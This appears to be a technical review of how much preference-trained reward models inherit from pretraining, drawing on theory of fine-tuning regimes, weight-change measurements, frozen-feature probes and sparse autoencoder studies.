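An invented example shows how this difference affects learning. Every fine-tuning example has a target score of 1 and contains two features. One is a new feature, unused in pretraining, that appears in all the examples. The other is an inherited feature, used at strength 1 in pretraining, that is different in each example. The network can fit the data by assigning a coefficient of 1 to the new feature, or to every inherited feature, or by splitting the score between the new and inherited features. The table shows the new feature's coefficient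 after training, found by minimizing the total penalty. The column for fixed features shows the result of purely lazy training from the same weights.

| Number of examples | Fixed features | Rich training, λ = 0 | Rich training, λ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

With one example, the inherited feature gets 98% of the score in every column. The data don't favor it over the new feature, so the preference comes from the starting weights. With more examples, the new feature becomes the simpler explanation, because one coefficient can replace many. The networks that can change their features then shift towards it much faster than the lazy network.

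Feedback can therefore bring an unused feature into use, but this takes more evidence than an inherited feature would need. The kind of evidence also matters, since a single example with only the new feature and a target score of 1 would force that feature's coefficient to 1 in every column.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

Anguita and colleagues classify fine-tuning by two properties of the penalty. One is the ℓ-order, the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient grows by 1%. An ℓ-order of 1, typical of rich training, means the penalty is proportional to the coefficient's size, which favors solutions that use few features. An ℓ-order of 2, typical of lazy training, means the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, which favors spreading the score over many features.

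Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%. It is −1 when doubling the coefficient halves the penalty, and 0 when the coefficient has no effect on the penalty.

The table applies their formulas to one setting in or near each regime. The readout scale is 0, the fine-tuned coefficient is 1, and the inherited feature had strength 1 in pretraining. The last two columns describe the penalty on the inherited feature.

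| Regime | c | λ | Cost of new feature relative to inherited one | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 0.01 | −0.9999 | 1.4 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 0.01 | 0.99 | 12 | 1.96 | −0.95 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | 0.01 | −0.9 | 2.8 | 1.43 | −0.43 |

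Lazy fine-tuning, which stays close to its starting weights, can still be independent of pretraining. When the absolute scale is 100, the initial weights are so large that the network can learn the pretraining task by barely changing them, so the weights that fine-tuning starts from contain almost no trace of what the network learned.

A large readout scale has the same effect. With an absolute scale of 0.01 and a readout scale of 10, the penalties on new and inherited features differ by no more than about 2%. By analogy, a reward model whose new head starts with very large weights might depend less on its pretrained features, even if training hardly changes its backbone.

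Evidence that a reward model's features changed during preference training doesn't show that its values came from the feedback. In one rich regime, training changes the features but the outcome still depends on pretraining. This is the regime in the last column of the earlier table, where the inherited feature dominated when there was only one example and the new feature did after a few.

Anguita and colleagues proved that the sum of the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence always lies between 1 and 2. The strongest possible dependence, −1, therefore requires an ℓ-order of 2. Richer training, which has a lower ℓ-order, limits how much pretraining can influence a feature, but it rules out that influence entirely only when the ℓ-order reaches 1.

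In this network, the relative scale affects how the two layers share the function that pretraining finds, but not which function it finds. If the second layer holds most of the weight, resetting that layer erases much of what the network learned. Two pretrained networks with identical outputs can therefore pass on different amounts to the models built from them. If the same is true of language models, comparing the outputs of two base models would not be enough to predict how strongly each will influence a reward model.

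The best regime depends on how much the two tasks' features overlap. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error on new data with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and their simulations of networks with 5,000 features agreed with the calculations. When the tasks shared no features, error was lowest near the rich regime that is independent of pretraining. The lazy, dependent regime did best when the tasks used the same features, and the rich, dependent regime did best when the second task needed only some of the first task's features. That last case is probably the closest to reward modeling, if human preferences draw on a small part of what a language model has learned.

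### Tests on image networks and Transformers

The theory extends *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023), in which Lippl and Lindsey derived the fine-tuning penalty for networks that start pretraining from almost zero weights. In that special case, the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence add up to exactly 1. Lippl and Lindsey also identified the "nested feature selection" regime, in which fine-tuning picks out a small subset of the pretrained features.

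In a second type of network, with one hidden layer of neurons whose features can change direction, pretraining helped even when the features needed for the new task were only similar to the pretrained ones. The theoretical result for these networks is less direct, because it describes the solution with the smallest total weight change, which ordinary gradient descent may not find.

Lippl and Lindsey proposed shrinking all the weights after pretraining to cause nested feature selection. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by pretraining on 98 classes and fine-tuning on the other two. Shrinking the weights improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 and left it with fewer active dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining. In a Vision Transformer, which applies the kind of architecture used in language models to images, both shrinking and enlarging the weights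 reduced accuracy. This network already showed signs of nested feature selection before any rescaling. The right scale evidently depends on the architecture, and Lippl and Lindsey note that their theory of shallow networks cannot explain the difference.

Anguita and colleagues used the same division of CIFAR-100 to test their three scales on ResNet-18. Making the early layers smaller relative to the last ones before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as did a smaller overall scale. A smaller final layer at the start of fine-tuning helped with an intermediate number of examples. The individual settings did not always rank in the same order, but smaller early layers still helped with a different optimizer, a 60/40 division of the classes, and fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers.

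They also pretrained a one-layer Transformer on modular addition and multiplication (arithmetic on remainders) with three divisors, then fine-tuned it on modular arithmetic with the same three and six others. Error was generally lower when the embedding weights, which turn input symbols into lists of numbers, were initially smaller. Divisors that shared no prime factors with the pretraining ones were noticeably harder to learn, which suggests that the network was reusing features tied to those factors.

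These experiments show that the scales affect fine-tuning in networks more complicated than the one in the theory. But none of them used language or preference data, and they do not show which regime a typical reward model is in. Two of the three scales are set before pretraining, so a developer who downloads a finished base model can't choose them.

### The learning rate

The theory assumes infinitely small steps, so it leaves out the learning rate, which developers choose. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined the learning rate's effect on four language models with about 1 billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They used supervised learning to fine-tune the models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant dialogues, and compared runs that had reached the same training loss.

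At equal loss, models trained with higher learning rates had internal features that had rotated further from their pretrained directions, and they scored lower on six tests of general ability. Rofin and colleagues traced the extra rotation to individual training steps. Doubling the size of a step moved the features roughly twice as far but reduced the loss by less than twice as much, so larger steps moved the features more for the same improvement.

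A diagonal linear network behaved similarly. When trained with small steps, it fitted the new task and stayed close to its pretrained features, while large steps erased many of the pretrained features that the new task did not need.

The choice of pretrained checkpoint also mattered. In SmolLM3-3B, a fixed amount of fine-tuning caused about the same movement for checkpoints from most of pretraining, but much more for those from the final phase, when the developers had lowered the pretraining learning rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute this increase to sharpness, a measure of how strongly small weight changes affect the model, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

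Two reward models with the same base model, comparisons and training loss could therefore inherit different amounts from that base model if their developers used different learning rates. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured features and general ability but not values, and because supervised fine-tuning keeps the output layer that a reward model replaces.

### Learning a preference direction from random weights

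Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, asked how much feedback a reward model needs to learn a feature that it doesn't yet have. In their setup, each response is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is a polynomial function of u, the response's position along one hidden direction, and it has a maximum. It could describe a preference for detail up to a point, for example. The reward model is trained on the true reward plus noise and has to learn the direction.

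The model has two layers, and each neuron in the first layer starts out pointing in a random direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and the hidden one is only about 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. This small overlap makes the training signal weak, and the signal is weaker still when the simplest component of the reward curve has a higher degree (a linear trend has degree 1, a parabola has degree 2, and so on). If the lowest degree is p and there are d dimensions, standard training needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples to find the hidden direction, or d if p is 1.

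Higuchi and colleagues give high-reward examples more influence by multiplying each one's loss by e^(y/β₁), where y is the observed reward and β₁ is a temperature. At β₁ = 1, an example with reward 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with reward 0, and at β₁ = 10 it counts only 1.2 times as much. These multipliers have the same form as the exponential factor in KL-penalized training.

The weighting helps because it changes the curve that the neurons learn from. Near the start of training, their signal comes from y · e^(y/β₁), which equals y + y²/β₁ plus smaller terms. For example, the lowest-degree component of the reward curve −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) has degree 4, but the curve's square contains a component of degree 2. With 1,000 dimensions, the number of examples needed to find the direction therefore falls from the order of 1,000³, or a billion, to the order of 1,000 × β₁², ignoring constants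 and logarithmic factors.

The main theorem covers any upper-bounded polynomial curve, under a mild condition on the neurons. If the temperature is above a threshold that does not depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons will very probably find the hidden direction. Too low a temperature would concentrate training on a few high-reward examples before the feature had formed. A needlessly high one removes the benefit of weighting, and in the case above, doubling β₁ quadruples the number of examples required. Refining the rough direction to an overlap of 0.9 in the same case then takes on the order of 100,000 × β₁² more examples.

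Training then freezes the first layer and fits the second. Higuchi and colleagues bound how much reward a language model loses when it is optimized against the finished reward model. Fitting the second layer on more examples shrinks one part of the bound, but not another part, which depends on how accurately the first layer found the direction.

The result is theoretical, and its setup differs from ordinary reward modeling. The feedback consists of numerical rewards, not comparisons, and training weights examples by their reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not do. Most importantly for inheritance, the model starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained features. The theorem shows that feedback alone can create a preference feature, given enough examples. It does not cover a model whose pretrained features already include a similar one that fits most of the feedback. Such a model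 could rely on the inherited feature, as the diagonal network did after a single example.

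## How far fine-tuning moves the weights

The theories of lazy and rich training concern features, but many studies measure weights instead because they are easier to compare. Anyone with a model's files from before and after training can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference is usually small, and what an auditor can infer from it depends on the measure, the training settings and the direction of the change.

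### Measures of weight change

Suppose a model has four weights, (3, −4, 1, 2), and training changes them to (3, −4, 1.1, 1.9). The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √0.02, or about 0.14. Both tend to grow with the number of weights, so they are hard to compare between models of different sizes. The relative gap corrects for this:

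Relative gap = Σ|w − w′| / (Σ|w| + Σ|w′|)

Here w is a weight before training and w′ is the same weight afterwards. In the example, the relative gap is 0.2 / (10 + 10) = 0.01. The denominator counts the weights twice, so a gap of 0.01 means the total change was about 2% of the weights' total size.

Angular distance is the angle between two sets of weights, each treated as an arrow, divided by 180 degrees. The angle in the example is about 1.5 degrees, which gives a distance of 0.008. Two large, unrelated random sets of weights are almost at right angles, so their angular distance is close to 0.5.

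Other measures describe the pattern of the change, such as the share of weights that changed at all, which is half in the example, and the rank of the update to a weight matrix. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix changed. An update can change few weights and still have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns affects 0.02% of its weights but gives an update of rank 4,096. The rank would be only 1 if the same number were added to every weight.

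### From BERT to current language models

In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 109 million weights, on eight language-understanding tasks. They then measured how far its attention matrices had moved from the pretrained ones. The L1 distances ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 and the angular distances from 0.001 to 0.027, compared with 17 to 20 and 0.5 between two independent random initializations. The distance grew with the length of training, and was smallest for a task with 234 training steps and largest for one with 36,816.

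BERT could also learn the tasks with much larger changes to its weights. In a second experiment, Radiya-Dixit and Wang kept the pretrained values fixed and used training only to select which weights to set to zero. BERT performed nearly as well with up to 40% of its weights removed, even though most of these solutions were far from the pretrained weights in L1 distance. The method worked only on pretrained weights, so a model can end up far from its starting weights and still depend heavily on pretraining.

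Recent measurements also show small changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models using both SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the reward model. They used the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods.

| Model | Relative gap after reinforcement learning | Relative gap after SFT |
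|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 |

Reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.3% of their total size in both models, while SFT changed them by 0.7% in one and 1.9% in the other. Even with equal numbers of steps, the step sizes may have differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the type of feedback.

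### Which weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many weights changed in publicly released models. Reinforcement learning, which here includes DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the matrices, and in the four models checked for rank, the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. LoRA updates differ in that they change many weights in few directions.

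Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the training data. A model needs little adjustment, they argue, when it learns from responses that it was already likely to write. The comparisons that support this explanation include both SFT and DPO:

| Model | Method | Responses close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
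| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | 7.7% |

In a separate test, removing the KL penalty made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged without it and 69.8% with it. However, some of the models in the table came from different developers and probably differed in more than their data.

The counts also depend on how researchers decide whether two weights are equal. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which is a large change for a very small weight. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold that scales with the weight. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% through SFT.

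Zhu and colleagues then looked at which weights changed. Five reinforcement learning runs started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The changes also tended to lie outside each weight matrix's principal directions, which are the directions in which the matrix amplifies its inputs most. SFT altered those directions much more. Two released models trained on preference comparisons, one with DPO and one with a related method called SimPO, showed the same pattern as reinforcement learning.

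The base model thus influences which weights training changes, even when the feedback differs. This kind of inheritance concerns the weights' positions in a matrix, so two runs could still change the same weights in opposite directions and end up with opposite preferences.

### Rounding and step size

Much of the weights' apparent stability comes from rounding. Most current language models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size.

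In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models during reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but after rounding, about 99% were unchanged. The learning rate was 0.000003, and the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about that amount per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes around 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so these small movements can add up.

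Other experiments support this account. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise number format, and the model performed just as well but no weights stayed unchanged. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the effect by raising the learning rate. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights fell as reinforcement learning continued.

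Zhu and colleagues maintain that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency of fine-tuning to change certain parts of the network. They rewrote two layers of a model to compute the same function with different weights. Separate runs then changed the same weights in those layers only about as often as chance would predict, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. But the rewriting also changed which positions held small weights, and changes to small weights are the ones that survive rounding, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

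A count of unchanged weights is weak evidence that a model kept its original values, because the same training could produce a high count in one number format and a low count in another.

### Weight distance and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether weight distance predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to judge whether digits were odd or even, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve to forgetting across many runs and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

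| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| L2 weight distance, adjusted for sensitivity | 0.58 |
| L1 weight distance | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task, averaging over the original model's outputs, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the outputs of the model being trained. Some runs moved the weights a long way with little forgetting, and others caused a lot of forgetting with a small move. Adjusting the distance the weights moved for how strongly each weight affected the outputs made it a better predictor of forgetting, but KL divergence was still a much better one.

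Output divergence's advantage over weight distance as a predictor of forgetting is less certain in large language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets, equivalent to an R² of about 0.27 in a linear fit. These results don't show that weight distance is a better predictor, and neither study measured whether a model had kept its values.

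### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The linear approximation explains why distance predicts behavior poorly. For a small weight change Δ, the change in a reward model's score is approximately

∇r · Δ = ‖∇r‖ · ‖Δ‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the weight change and the gradient of the score. Weight distance measures only ‖Δ‖. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/84,000 with the gradient. A move along the gradient therefore changes the score about 84,000 times as much as a typical random move of the same length. Training doesn't choose directions at random, so even a short move can have a large effect.

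Large changes to the weights can also leave a network's output unchanged. If a network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, a researcher can rotate the output of the first and build the opposite rotation into the second. The rotations cancel, even though each matrix may now be as far from its original as an unrelated matrix would be. Zhu and colleagues used such rotations to rewrite the layers in their overlap experiment.

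Reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-32B's weights by only about 0.3%, but the model became much better at competition mathematics. Meng and colleagues compared the original model's next-token probabilities with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The probabilities were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. When they replaced a small fraction of the tokens with the original model's choices as the trained models wrote solutions, at positions where the trained and original models disagreed, accuracy fell to the original level. Inserting a small fraction of the trained models' tokens into the original model's solutions recovered the gains.

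A few choices early in a response may account for much of such an effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rank-64 LoRA raised a model's accuracy from about 42% to 75%. The original model reached 78% when it continued an opening written by the trained model, while the trained model reached only 44% when it continued an opening written by the original. Both examples concern mathematical ability, but an equally small change to the weights could matter as much for a preference.

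*PRISM* (2026) found that models can move nearly the same distance from their starting weights during reinforcement learning and still perform differently. The paper tracked two model families for 960 steps, starting from either a pretrained model or one with additional training. The L2 distance followed nearly the same curve from both starting points, with most of it accumulating in the first 200 to 400 steps.

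### Learning rate and parameterization

How far the weights move also depends on training choices that have little to do with the feedback. A higher learning rate or a longer run usually moves them farther, while a penalty on distance from the starting weights keeps them closer. Distances under LoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to compare because the learning rate applies to different weights in each.

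In experiments with 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary results suggested a factor closer to 15 for runs of up to roughly 100 steps. One reason for the larger factor in short runs is that LoRA effectively starts slowly and speeds up. Its correction to the weights is a matrix product, BA, in which B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown.

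The best learning rate can also depend on the rank. When Thinking Machines divided the correction by its rank, the best rate varied by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) identifies a second regime, in which the best rate is inversely proportional to the rank. The regime depends on how developers initialize and scale the correction.

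According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. If that rate is too low, a reward model might stay close to its base model because it learned too little from the comparisons. An auditor could mistake this undertraining for a strong influence from the base model's values.

How far A and B move from their own starting values is not informative either, because multiplying every entry of B by 10 and dividing every entry of A by 10 leaves BA unchanged, so the model computes the same scores. Thinking Machines showed that developers training with Adam can also rescale the matrices, their learning rates and the scaling factor together without changing what the model learns. To make a meaningful comparison, researchers have to multiply the matrices first and measure the change in the full weight matrix.

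### What this implies for reward models

No one appears to have published measurements of how far fine-tuning moves a reward model's weights. The studies above concern classifiers and language models that write responses, so any conclusion about reward models is indirect.

The training settings suggest that a reward model's weights also move a short distance. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reward model for a single pass through about 33,000 prompts, with 64 prompts per step, or around 500 steps. The learning rate started at 0.000009 and fell to a tenth of that. If each step moved a weight by the current learning rate, always in the same direction, the total movement would be about 0.0026, or 13% of a weight of 0.02. If the direction varied at random, the total would be about 0.00013, or 0.65%. The second figure is within the range Meng and colleagues measured in language models, but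 both figures are rough estimates.

A reward model's performance would not show where in this range it lies. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the reward model's performance. Two reward models could therefore be equally accurate even if their weights had moved noticeably different distances.

The labels also contain little information compared with the size of the model. A ranking of nine responses, the largest that OpenAI's labelers produced, contains at most 18.5 bits, so 33,000 rankings contain at most about 610,000 bits. Thinking Machines used a similar calculation to explain why rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 correction has about 3 million weights, which should be more than enough to store the information in the labels. A small update should therefore be enough,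 but ordinary training may make a larger one.

The number of weights that reward model training would change is harder to predict. DPO is the closest comparison because it uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but it left anywhere from about 7% to 95% of weights unchanged in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. They explain that models change less when they train on responses like their own, but this may not apply to a reward model, which no longer writes responses. Zhu and colleagues' theory does not directly apply either, because it assumes that each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's output probabilities close to their previous values. Reward model training has no such constraint.

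Finally, a distance calculated over the whole model barely reflects movement in the head, because a linear head with 4,097 weights makes up about 0.00006% of a model with 7 billion. Developers may also train the head faster than the backbone. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the head and 0.00001 for the rest of a 7-billion-weight reward model. The head could therefore account for much of what the model learns from the comparisons while the measured distance stays close to zero.

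## How well frozen pretrained features predict human preferences

Researchers can test whether preference training has to create new features by freezing the backbone, training only a linear head on the comparisons, and measuring how much accuracy they lose relative to full training. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. This test is more direct than measuring weight changes, because small changes do not show whether new features were needed.

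A small gap means the starting model already had features that predict preferences nearly as well as any that full training produced, but the fully trained model may not use those features. Suppose one inherited feature tracks whether a response is correct, another tracks its length, and each predicts the labelers' choice in 70% of comparisons. A head trained on the frozen features could rely mainly on correctness, and a fully trained model mainly on length. Their accuracy would be about the same, but they would rank a short, correct answer and a long, incorrect one differently.

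A large gap is also ambiguous. The starting model may lack the necessary features, it may have them in a form that a linear head can't use, or the comparisons may be too few or too noisy to train the head to use them.

### Linear heads on a vision-language model

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights that reads both images and text. The linear head averaged the features of a response's tokens at one layer and combined the averages using 2,048 weights. Both versions learned from the same 15,000 comparisons in RLAIF-V, a dataset in which AI models judged the responses. The last column of the table shows the linear head's lead over guessing divided by the fully trained model's lead.

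| Test | Frozen backbone | Full training | Share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out RLAIF-V comparisons | 55.1% | 63.7% | 37% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 57.7% | 68.6% | 41% |
| VL-RewardBench, without items found in RLAIF-V | 67.2% | 72.7% | 76% |

Full training helped considerably, at least in these single runs. But the frozen backbone contained more useful information than the first head had extracted. Li and colleagues trained another head on it with 15,000 pairs that needed no judge. Each pair was a web caption and a copy with one detail changed, such as the color of a fence. This head reached 67.3% on Multimodal RewardBench and 74.7% on the VL-RewardBench items, close to or above the fully trained model's scores.

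The second head still trailed on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories that Li and colleagues consider most informative, scoring 57.4% against 61.3%. These five exclude a category in which response length distorts the results. The captions were also longer than the RLAIF-V responses, so the second head was trained on more text. Even so, much of the original gap evidently came from the comparisons rather than missing features.

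Accuracy also depends on which layer the head reads. Reward models usually use the last layer, but the best layer for a head trained on frozen features was four layers below the top in the 2B model and twelve below in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy on the five categories by 5.8 percentage points. A test of frozen features that uses only the last layer can therefore underestimate what the starting model encodes.

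All these backbones were instruction-tuned, so some of the useful features may not come from pretraining.

### Equal accuracy with different scores

Reward models with the same frozen features can favor different things, depending on the comparisons used to train them. Li and colleagues trained two heads on the same frozen 2B backbone, one with the caption edits that CLIP, a model that matches text to images, detected most clearly, and the other with those it detected least. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories. But on VL-RewardBench, one head scored 72.0% on hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

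Accuracy on comparisons also did not predict how well a head could choose among one model's responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt. On a set of hard questions about images, the head on the 2B backbone chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points more often than the head on the 8B backbone. But the 2B head was less accurate on comparisons in the five benchmark categories, at 60.2% versus 65.8% for the 8B head.

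They then retrained a head on the policies' own responses, which automatic checks had sorted into right and wrong. When this head selected captions, the share that mentioned absent objects fell by 5.1 points compared with the policies' default captions. They used the same automatic check to label the captions and to measure this improvement, so the result does not show that the captions were better in other ways. The head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2B and 8B heads trained on edited captions.

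The responses compared in benchmarks often come from different models and differ in obvious ways, whereas in best-of-N selection a reward model must rank similar responses from one policy. A head trained on frozen features could therefore nearly match a fully trained reward model on a benchmark but still rank a policy's responses quite differently.

### ProbeRM and the adapted backbone

A frozen backbone may have been fine-tuned before it was frozen. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first used LoRA and 95,017 comparisons to turn two Qwen3 language models into ordinary reward models. They then froze the adapted backbones and trained five linear heads to reproduce the scores that two other AI models had given responses for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. The final reward is the average of the five outputs.

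Wang and colleagues also tested the heads without the first step, which comes closer to measuring what the starting model contains. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted backbone with five new heads | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| Original backbone with five new heads | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| Adapted backbone with its ordinary reward head | 61.25% | 62.46% |

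Adapting the backbone improved the five-head version by only 1.3 and 2.1 points, so features that existed before the 95,017 comparisons were enough for most of its performance. The original backbone with five heads even outperformed the ordinary reward model, but that comparison favors the heads because they learned from detailed scores for 18,800 responses and the ordinary reward model did not.

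The heads were also much larger than the one in Li and colleagues' experiment. Each head on the 4B model took 30,720 inputs from six layers, more than the number of training responses. A linear head of that size could fit almost any set of training scores, so only its accuracy on new responses is evidence about the features.

### Rewards without preference training

Researchers can also try to read a reward from a language model without training a head. The simplest method scores a response by its log-likelihood, log π(y|x), so more probable responses score higher. Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-2B and got 56.3% on Multimodal RewardBench and 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, only slightly better than guessing.

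Selecting by log-likelihood did much better on the hard questions, for which the policy's most common answer was wrong 32% of the time. It beat choosing the most common answer by 9.2 points, and the trained 2B head beat it by 10.8, but the difference between log-likelihood and the trained head was not statistically significant. Whether a model's probabilities are a useful reward thus depends heavily on the task.

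A model may also contain moral distinctions that do not show up in its direct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) looked for such distinctions in four pretrained models without using human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts by labeling a few moral claims true or false at random. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim and removes contradictions. It usually keeps a change if the change makes the labels easier for the model to predict from one another.

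The resulting labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time on 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. When questioned directly, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only slightly above chance. On another benchmark, the method raised this model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons.

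Pretraining alone can therefore supply much of the information needed to predict some human moral judgments. Both benchmarks were public before developers trained these models, so memorization may explain part of the result. The task also differed from reward modeling, because the models classified short statements instead of scoring competing responses.

### Probing individual qualities

A linear probe is a linear head that researchers use to find out what a model's features encode. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to classify responses by harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For a reward model in the Llama 3.1 8B family, the probes averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline named after the instruction-tuned Llama model. The largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, and the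 other gains were between 2 and 5 points.

Even these small gains may exaggerate how much the features changed. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes simply predicted the more common label. It is also unclear whether the baseline was trained on preference data, because Huo and colleagues list it under the original model's name but describe the baselines as trained on such data. If it was, the gap is between two reward models rather than between a reward model and its starting weights.

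Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to train a language model, and found correlations above 0.8 between the reward models' probe accuracy and the language models' win rates. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' best-of-N results, because the ten reward models differed in size and in how much preference data they had seen, and either difference could have raised both probe accuracy and win rates.

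Preference training can make preferences harder to read from a model's features. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights. For each comparison, they subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one and tested whether a linear probe could recognize the direction of the difference. The KTO and GRPO methods made this easier, but DPO and the related method ORPO made it harder in the Llama and Qwen models.

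### Sparse autoencoders and shared features

A probe can show that information is present but not which concepts carry it. To find those concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. A crosscoder does this for two models together, so researchers can see which features the models share.

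Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to compare each language model before and after preference training. All six training methods preserved most of the starting model's features. KTO and ORPO preserved the most, even though they had opposite effects on the probes. ORPO also reduced the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. ORPO weakened many of the shared features without removing them, so we can't tell much about how a model uses its features by counting how many survive.

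The evidence from an actual reward model is less direct. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs examined a reward model with about 7 billion weights, trained on Anthropic's dataset of assistant dialogues. Six autoencoders each produced about 32,000 features. Riggs then removed individual features and measured how the reward changed.

One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for a polite "No problem!" after thanks. Adding a phrase like "No problem!" to an answer could raise its reward without improving its content. Removing the features reduced these effects but usually did not eliminate them.

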